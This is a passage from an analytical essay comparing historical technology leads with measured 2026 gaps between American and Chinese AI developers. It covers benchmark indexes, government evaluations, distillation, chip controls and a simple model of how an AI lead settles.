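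Brow credits secrecy with protecting the lead until 1991, which is hard to reconcile with what the Soviets had read by 1975, though secrecy may still have hidden the materials and manufacturing methods. The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 is a more serious problem for Brow's figure, because it came before anyone could test the aircraft against the defences of the rival they were meant to defeat. After that, the lead lasted partly because nobody of similar strength was competing.

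The end date is also uncertain. Brow dates it by a countermeasure, choosing 2002, about when Chinese and Russian defences designed to keep American forces at a distance were emerging and an American think tank published its first papers on them. If the lead lasted until another country had its own stealth fighter in service, it ended in 2017 with China's J-20, 34 years after the F-117. Adding stealth to the fourteen leads raises the median from 31 to 36 months and the share surviving five years from 40 to 44 per cent, whichever date is used.

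### What separates short leads from long ones

Rivals tend to respond quickly to an advantage they can see in use, but only when responding is easy. Every radar pulse could be detected, and U-boats could respond by diving or carrying a receiver. Codebreaking left few traces, and several breaks lasted for years. Stealth aircraft were shown on television in 1991, but the next country to field them took another 26 years.

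Cost protects a lead only against rivals who cannot or will not pay. Rivals can learn a stock predictor for almost nothing once a journal publishes it. The atomic bomb required enormous factories, but the Soviet Union thought it had to build them and did so within four years.

Unwritten skill is harder to buy, but it moves with the people who have it. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) describes engineers who need specialised know-how that no publication contains. They can develop it themselves, which is slow, or ask a colleague who has it, often one at a competitor. Baseball teams instead hired Oakland's staff. A team of Lockheed's machinists and designers might have been enough to build a stealth aircraft, whereas blueprints alone would not.

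Some leads last because rivals aren't trying. The Soviet Union and the United States sent people into space within a month of each other, but no third country did so for four decades. GCHQ's six-year lead in public-key cryptography may be another example, since the technique was hardly practical at the time. An observer can't tell from the length of a lead alone whether rivals failed or never tried.

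These data are least useful for judging how much it matters whether the holder keeps improving, because each row records a single advance. Medallion's 31 years probably contain many short leads, one after another. In Bostrom's six races, the United States was first four times and the Soviet Union twice, so winning one race did not guarantee winning the next. Bostrom also suggests that a follower who is too far behind may be unable to use the leader's advances, which would let a large lead grow. The stealth case fits this idea, but the short wartime leads never became large enough to test it.

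Holders can also shorten their own leads by selling or sharing their technology. Britain got its long-range missiles in 1968 by buying them from the United States. In a comment on Bostrom's chapter, posted in Katja Grace's online reading guide *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a small group with a new technology will usually sell or lease it, because the technology is worth more when more people use it. He sees war as the main exception, since a sale might arm the enemy, but even then he expects allies to share the technology until only a handful of competing sides remain.

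## Measured gaps between AI developers

Several organisations measure current leads in AI and publish their methods, whereas historians had to reconstruct the leads in codebreaking and radar from archives. The organisations' estimates for 2026 range from a couple of weeks to about eight months, mostly because they measure different things.

### How to read a lag off an index

An index combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score per model. An analyst measures how far behind a follower is by counting the time since the leader first passed the follower's best score.

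Data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026 give an example. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July, and it scores 157.3. These are the American models that set records around that level:

| Model | Developer | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 |
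| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 |

Kimi K3's score falls between two American records. Its lag is 4.4 months counting from GPT-5.4 Pro, the first record-setting model above it, or 5.3 months counting from GPT-5.3 Codex, the last one below it.

The lag also grows every day until the follower releases something better. The day before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the best Chinese model on the index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, whose score American models had passed seven months earlier. The announcement cut the Chinese lag from about seven months to 4.4. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives an example of the lag growing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor the model it was compared with had changed.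 A model's lag is shortest on its release day, so an average over many days is a fairer guide.

### Why eight points came out as four months

Epoch AI's 8-point gap for open-weight models in early 2026 corresponds to about seven months of progress, yet the reported lag was four.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI treats ties. It recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as having caught up with an earlier closed model if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in those data, but its plausible range was 148 to 159, so it might have equalled closed models several points above it. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

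The 90 per cent interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or six to just over nine months at 14 points a year, so the last month is within the margin of error.

The rule on ties also tends to shorten the lag of models with few benchmark results, because such a model has a wide range of possible scores and can plausibly tie with much stronger ones. Six months is the better estimate of how long ago closed models reached the level that open ones have now. Epoch AI warns that even this may be too short, because open models do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their best models.

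The trend in the gap is clearer than its size. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that open models lagged by an average of three months and about 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025. Open models were therefore not catching up in the first months of 2026, and may have fallen slightly further behind.

### Tests by governments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates an ability θ for the student and a difficulty δ for the question:

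probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. By this formula, GPT-5.5 would have a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, it matched models only two months old. The difference comes from the benchmarks that CAISI added. On public mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent, about the same as GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 per cent, compared with 78 for GPT-5.5. On a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen, it scored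 46 per cent, compared with 79 for GPT-5.5.

The American agency fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, which limited its ability to favor American models. Its finding is also consistent with Epoch AI's index, which scores DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150.0. However, the eight-month lag applies only to DeepSeek. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K2.6 four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, and that model was only about five months behind by Epoch AI's scores.

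The next Chinese model CAISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of two Anthropic models, one less than a month old and the other two months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to the six-month-old GPT-5.2 and similar in cyber skills to the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills so that defenders know how long they have to prepare before anyone can download today's strongest capabilities without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks that models must attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months old on the short tasks,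 but on a network it got only as far as a model that was almost seven months old. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. Earlier open models, released between January and September 2025, trailed by six to ten months.

In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not estimate the lag in months, but the gap in capability was large. On a 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. The best American models could take full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 exploit tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

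By October, Z.ai had a stronger model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts that model six to seven months behind on cyber skills and reports a lag of about seven months on a test of following furniture assembly from photographs.

| Measured by | Period or date | Follower | Skills tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese model | General | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
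| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Best open model | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open model | General | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
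| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |

The first two rows look contradictory, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and leading American ones are closed. The difference comes partly from their rules for when a model has caught up. Epoch AI counts a Chinese model as level only if it comes within one point of the American one, which is much stricter than the 5 per cent rule. American open models such as Meta's Llama also shortened the open lag in 2024, while China had no model above GPT-4 until May 2024. That was 14 months after GPT-4's release, the longest lag in the range.

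### One model, five different lags

The measured gap between Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and the leading US models depends heavily on the test. The headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put it at a couple of weeks. The article quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that the model had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog analysis by scaling01 (2026), found a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on an early estimate of Epoch AI's score. Trend lines fitted to Epoch AI's scores gave 6.1 months. Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time, and got 95 days, or about three months.

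The choice of tasks explains much of this. Tests of agents and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index, by scaling01's count. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had a similar slant, with no cyber tests and hardly any serious mathematics. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

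The gap can range from nothing to very large even within one subject. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known weaknesses in software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a weakness into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. Epoch AI's cyber index draws on about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure the second skill, according to its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. This probably lengthens the lag the index shows.

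Developers can also train with public benchmarks in mind, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private benchmarks and found that the public ones underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private results can also be biased against Chinese models, because testers who want to keep their questions secret may run those models through other companies' servers, which can make the models perform worse.

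The measured gap also depends on how much computing each model is allowed to use. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes work by Lyptus Research, which rates models by how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks they can complete. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months too, so closed models can handle tasks about twice as long. But when Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) instead of two million, its task length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the measured pace, that increase equals ten months of progress, which is more than the lag between open and closed models. A comparison that gives two models different numbers of tokens could therefore greatly exaggerate the gap between them, hide it, or reverse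 it.

### Gaps in per cent

Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, and these figures have been shrinking fast. Stanford's 2.7 per cent margin in March 2026 was an early example. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap at 10 to 15 per cent on average over the previous year, then 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October.

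None of these percentages converts directly into months, because benchmark scores cannot go above 100. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent on a set of graduate science questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90, a gap of 6 points. On difficult hacking puzzles they scored 71 and 32, a gap of 39 points. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 2.7 times DeepSeek's on the science questions and 5.2 times DeepSeek's on the puzzles. The second gap is therefore more than six times as large in points but only about twice as large in odds. As models approach full marks, the gap in points has to shrink even if the lead in months stays the same.

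The gap has also narrowed on Epoch AI's scale, which has no ceiling. The best Chinese model was 10.7 points behind the best American one just before Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026, 8.9 points behind just before Kimi K3 came out in July, and 5.2 points behind in mid-August. The American record rose by less than a point over those three months, so the narrowing came from better Chinese models.

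### How long a laboratory holds first place

The same Epoch AI data show which company had the highest-scoring public model on any date. OpenAI's GPT-4 had held first place for almost a year when Anthropic passed it in February 2024. Since then the leading company has changed often.

| Company in first place | From | Days held |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
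| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 84 or more |

The eight completed spells lasted a median of 78 days, but OpenAI held first place for 73 per cent of the whole period because it kept replacing its own records. Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new record was set every 53 days on average, and OpenAI set ten of the 13. This is a renewed lead in the sense used earlier, and rivals interrupted it three times.

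Some of these changes are too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points and Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8, but the uncertainty on each score is several points. The time a rival needs to match a record is equally sensitive to small score differences. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points after 84 days, but no rival beat o3 until Google DeepMind did after 216 days.

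### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these measurements start from the day a company releases a model, but companies use their models before then. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, though this may not have been the same version that Anthropic launched on 7 April. scaling01 estimates that the model would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index, with a range of 158 to 166. The best public model in late February scored 156.2. At 14 points a year, Anthropic's staff had a model about four months ahead of the best public one, with a range of under two months to over eight.

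If both sides hold models back, the true lag is

true lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

The known correction for Kimi K3 is small. Mythos Preview was in use nine days before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, the first public model to beat Kimi K3's score, so the lag grows from 4.4 months to 4.7. The correction could be much larger for later models. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses they disclosed in December 2026, and had kept the findings secret since the summer. If a leader withholds a model for four months and its rival releases immediately, Raschka's three-month lag becomes seven. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private.

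Nobody outside the companies knows how long American and Chinese laboratories hold models before releasing them, but the American delay may be growing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that some American laboratories were slowing releases because of security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead. Such delays narrow the gap between public models even if the laboratories' capabilities don't change. However, Z.ai also limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners at first, so the follower's delay is no longer zero either.

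A measured lag is also only the time since the leader was where the follower is now, which may differ from the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, compared with a measured lag of about five. Raschka's figures suggest that this forecast was too slow. On the index Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5, a close relative of Mythos Preview, by 4 November, seven months after the launch. But Artificial Analysis's indexes have tended to show shorter Chinese lags than Epoch AI's, so this is not a clean test of the forecast. Other observers expect the lag to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that it could reach nine months as chip controls and a crackdown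 on distillation take effect.

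## How AI capabilities reach rivals, and what slows them

Ahmed forecasts a nine-month lag and treats chips and distillation as the main things keeping Chinese laboratories close to American ones. Chinese developers also read published research, build on each other's released models and hire experienced people. American prosecutors say they have received stolen secrets as well. How long an AI lead lasts depends partly on which of these routes matter most, because a leader can block some far more easily than others.

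### Published research and released weights

*Two Loops* (2026), a paper by researchers at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that China's leading laboratories have mostly published the details of their models, and that this openness helps the laboratories improve faster. Releasing a model's weights gives rivals more than published details do, because they can then start from the finished model.

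The newsletter post *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* describes one way capabilities reach rivals, based on accounts from people in the industry. DeepSeek releases a strong *base model*, which has been through the main and most expensive stage of training. Other companies then close the remaining gap through *post-training*, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, estimated in November 2025 that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to get near the best open models. Some had started only after DeepSeek's success, he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2025).

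This route helps followers catch up with each other more than with the leader, because the best American models are closed. It also helps the Americans, since prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models (Hsiao 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*).

The closest precedent for a published AI training method is a stock predictor published in a finance journal. A predictor becomes less profitable as more traders use it, but a training method works just as well however many laboratories adopt it. Using the method also takes thousands of chips, so in that respect published AI research is more like Ufimtsev's work on radar scattering, which anyone could read but few countries could use to build an aircraft.

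### Knowing that something works

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept the training method secret, but 130 days later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares some AI advances to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one had shown it was possible. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's o1 within months, some using several times less computing power. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks from the announcement. In biology, a small academic team came close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The team's program scored about 80 on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.

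The 130 days are a rough guide at best. They understate OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. They also don't show the effect of the announcement alone, since DeepSeek may already have been working on reasoning, and US agencies say DeepSeek trained R1 partly on American models' answers.

Similarly, most baseball teams acted on the published research only after they saw Oakland win. But Oakland's rivals could look up the method, while DeepSeek had to work it out. GCHQ, by contrast, kept secret that public-key cryptography was possible, and outsiders took six years to reach the same idea.

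### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model (the *teacher*) many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model (the *student*) to produce similar ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records on the practice for a report carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one small project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further. The researchers warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

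In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say the companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. Much of the traffic went through "transfer stations", relay services that hide who is sending the requests.

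The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both first came out, so it could only have helped with later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 was released, which is enough time for the data to affect post-training, but probably not the main training run.

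Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July, when American officials raised it at talks in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is legal and common, but the dispute is about developers who use false accounts or break terms of service that restrict training competing models.

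The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The same official said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 without distillation. This is an executive's judgement, and his company was asking for tighter controls.

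### How much distillation adds

DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on about 800,000 of R1's worked answers, roughly 4 billion tokens, and reported the results in its R1 paper. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on two sets of competition mathematics questions (AIME and MATH) and one of graduate science questions (GPQA). Size is the number of parameters in use at once, in billions.

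| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student model scored 86 per cent as high as its teacher on MATH but only 36 per cent as high on the harder AIME, so the apparent benefit depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of a hundred or more for MATH, but only by a factor of several for GPQA. Across a broad range of skills, it guesses that the reduction is several-fold and doubts that it reaches tenfold. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so on that estimate distillation narrows their disadvantage without removing it. Developers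 still need *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from its own trial and error, to make a distilled model reason well in many settings.

The supply of answers probably isn't what limits distillation. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, gives Anthropic's counts of Chinese companies' exchanges with Claude: at least 28.8 million for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens, more than thirty times what DeepSeek used in its experiment. These counts are one company's allegations, and they leave out exchanges with other American models.

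The history of the gap doesn't fit the "main reason" claim well. By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's chart, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and 3 points behind in January 2025. The gap grew to about 9 points by November 2025. So most of the narrowing came before the campaigns the agencies describe or in their first months, and the gap widened as the campaigns continued. Distillation may still have kept it from widening further. SCSP warns that benchmark scores can't show which Chinese gains came from engineering and which were borrowed.

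Kimi K3's uneven skills are another clue. It scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, against 76.2 for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this is because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would have contained little for Kimi K3 to copy. But Kimi K3 also did badly on very hard mathematics, which those filters do not block. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber skills than overall, the opposite of what we would expect if the filters were the cause.

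Radar sets and public models both have to reveal something to rivals to be useful. A U-boat's radar receiver only warned its crew that an aircraft was near, and did not help the Germans build a better radar. Distillation gives rivals more, because a model's answers carry part of the skill that produced them.

### Staff and theft

Boston and Los Angeles got Oakland's methods by hiring people who knew them, and AI laboratories do the same. Epoch AI cites researchers who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral. But researchers also move toward the leaders. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that they also come for the computing power.

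Oakland was a poor club whose richer rivals could hire its staff away. In AI the leaders are richer than their rivals, so the movement of staff between the United States and China probably helps the United States more. But some researchers do return to China, and one of them may bring back what a team took years to learn, so counting how many people move can mislead.

Theft could end a lead much faster. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Stolen model weights would hurt the leader more than stolen trade secrets, because the weights contain the finished capability. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival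 can take most of it overnight, and cites RAND's finding that laboratories would probably need help to keep out a state.

Older technologies were harder to steal whole than an AI model is. A spy in a codebreaking bureau could reveal which ciphers it had broken, as Weisband probably did, but could not carry off the staff and the machines. The Germans recovered a complete 10-centimetre radar and still took more than a year to put effective receivers on U-boats. A thief with a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it. But the copy would start to become outdated immediately, because the thief could not learn from the weights alone how to train the next model.

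### Chips

Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and Wang estimates about seven times. The case for limiting China's supply is that followers need computing power for every other route by which capabilities reach them. Epoch AI points out that even if a follower learned a new method on the day a model came out, it would still need a training run of perhaps three months, during which the leader would move on. Finding out what works also takes experiments, and Chinese companies such as MiniMax use much more computing power on those than on final training runs.

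In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the Council's Chris McGuire similarly argues that distillation replaces only part of the training, so the United States should make the rest as hard as possible. Kimi K3 is also too large to run on an ordinary computer. Companies that download it free still need advanced chips, and American firms design almost all of those.

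Export controls have not made the Chinese lag grow steadily, however. Epoch AI thinks this is because the gap in computing power has not changed much either. It expects that gap to narrow little over the next two or three years, but is less sure after that because China may learn to make better chips. Chinese companies can also get around the controls by renting computing power from foreign data centres, and the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. On 16 November 2026 Washington said it would tighten the controls further.

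Rivals that are short of chips can rent them abroad or smuggle them in. Bletchley Park had a similar shortage of machines during the U-boat blackout of 1942 but could do neither, so a shortage of chips is easier to get around.

### What a leader can hold back

Access checks have had mixed results. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges, according to Just Security, an online journal. Between 22 April and 5 June, after Anthropic had publicly described the practice, operators linked to Alibaba made another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, by Anthropic's count, or about 640,000 exchanges a day.

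Chhabra said in July that Anthropic was closing such accounts "on the order of millions" a week. That is far more than 25,000, which suggests that new accounts are cheap or that Anthropic was counting something else. The US agencies also report that Chinese companies switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one. When a new Claude model was released, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. By comparison, the Germans needed about three months to fit their first radar receivers in the Bay of Biscay.

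The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. Some Chinese companies already test the answers they collect for such tampering, though each check adds to the cost of distillation. Altered answers could also hurt honest customers whom a provider wrongly suspects. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argues that distilled models may not keep up as detection improves.

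A developer can also hide the *reasoning trace*, the working that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary. A student model trained only on final answers has less to learn from, which is presumably why the agencies list extracting reasoning among the companies' more advanced tactics. They say MiniMax obtained reasoning from Claude and Gemini models, so the protection was incomplete. Hiding traces also works only if the developers of every comparable model do it, and anyone who downloads R1 can see its reasoning.

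Withholding a model altogether is the surest way to stop distillation, because rivals can't query it, but the leader then loses sales that help pay for chips. The model can still be stolen, and rivals can reach the same results on their own, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they separately found weaknesses in encryption.

### If the leader slows down

Many people in AI now want American companies to slow development for the sake of safety, and the usual objection is that China would catch up. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argued that this objection should be judged by how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, rather than by the current gap, because part of China's progress comes from those companies.

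They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown and American-derived parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic computing power, talent and data. The American-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and the help Chinese researchers get from American models. They prioritize distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and is comparatively easy to reduce.

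A simple calculation shows why the division matters. Suppose that leader and follower both normally gain v points a year, and that a share d of the follower's progress rises and falls with the leader's speed. If the leader slows to a fraction s of its normal speed, the gap closes each year by

v × (1 − d) × (1 − s)

With v at Epoch AI's 14 points a year and an illustrative gap of 7 points, or six months, the follower draws level after these times:

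| Share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader | Leader at half speed | Leader stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months |
| Half | 24 months | 12 months |
| Four fifths | 60 months | 30 months |

The table probably overstates the protection. If the leader slowed, the follower could still distil the leader's released models, so its borrowing would run out only as it neared the leader's level. Distillation can bring a student up to its teacher's level but does little to take it further, so d matters most for whether the follower could then overtake the leader.

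Nobody has measured d well. *America First*, a commentary written after Kimi K3's release, cites a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech and calls the whole argument speculative. It proposes estimating how much of each new foreign model derives from American models that were already publicly available. Chhabra's figures do not measure d, because they concern how far distillation has shortened the lead so far, not how fast Chinese laboratories would advance without it.

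Parrack has a different reason for thinking the United States has room to slow down, which is that its real lead is in computing power. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American laboratory could then match the Chinese pace with part of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. This depends on export controls holding, and on the laboratories using the extra time to protect their model weights.

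## Models and forecasts of how long an AI lead can last

American laboratories improve their models faster than Chinese laboratories would on their own, but Chinese laboratories close part of the gap by copying. The size of the lead depends on the balance between these two effects. The economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps described a similar balance in a 1966 paper on education and growth. In their model, a country's technology catches up with the best available at a speed proportional to the gap, and better-educated countries catch up faster. The gap never closes entirely because the best technology keeps improving.

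### A leader with a faster pace and a follower that copies

A version of their idea for AI needs one equation:

change in G per month = a − k × G

G is the gap between the leader and the follower, in points on Epoch AI's index. The leader's extra pace, a, is how many more points it would gain each month than the follower if the follower copied nothing. The diffusion rate, k, is the share of the gap that copying closes each month.

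Suppose a is 0.5 points a month and k is 0.1. These values are illustrative. The gap stops changing when a = k × G, which happens at 5 points. A gap that starts at some other size G0 moves towards that level:

G(t) = 5 + (G0 − 5) × e^(−0.1t)

Half of any departure from the settled gap of 5 points disappears in about seven months. If a breakthrough put the leader 13 points ahead, the gap would be 9 points after seven months and 7 after fourteen. Halving k doubles the settled gap to 10 points and the half-life to fourteen months.

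At Epoch AI's pace of 14 points a year, a gap of 5 points is a lead of 4.3 months. The follower gains 8 points a year from its own work and 6 from copying. If f is the follower's own pace as a share of the leader's, the lead in months settles at

lead = (1 − f) / k

Since f can't be less than zero, the lead can't settle above 1/k, or ten months, however fast the leader moves. If the leader doubled its pace to 28 points a year, the gap would more than triple to about 17 points, but the lead would rise only to seven months. A faster leader also gives the follower more to copy.

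The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models halved about every five months between September 2023 and January 2025, so a k of 0.1 is at least plausible. But by November 2025 the gap had roughly tripled. With fixed a and k, it can only move towards its settled level, so it can't fall and then rise. At least one of a and k must have changed.

### When the lead speeds up the leader's own research

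AI models also help with AI research. Suppose each point of capability adds r points a month to the pace of the laboratory that has it. Both laboratories benefit, but the leader's model is G points better, so it gains an extra r × G a month:

change in G per month = a + (r − k) × G

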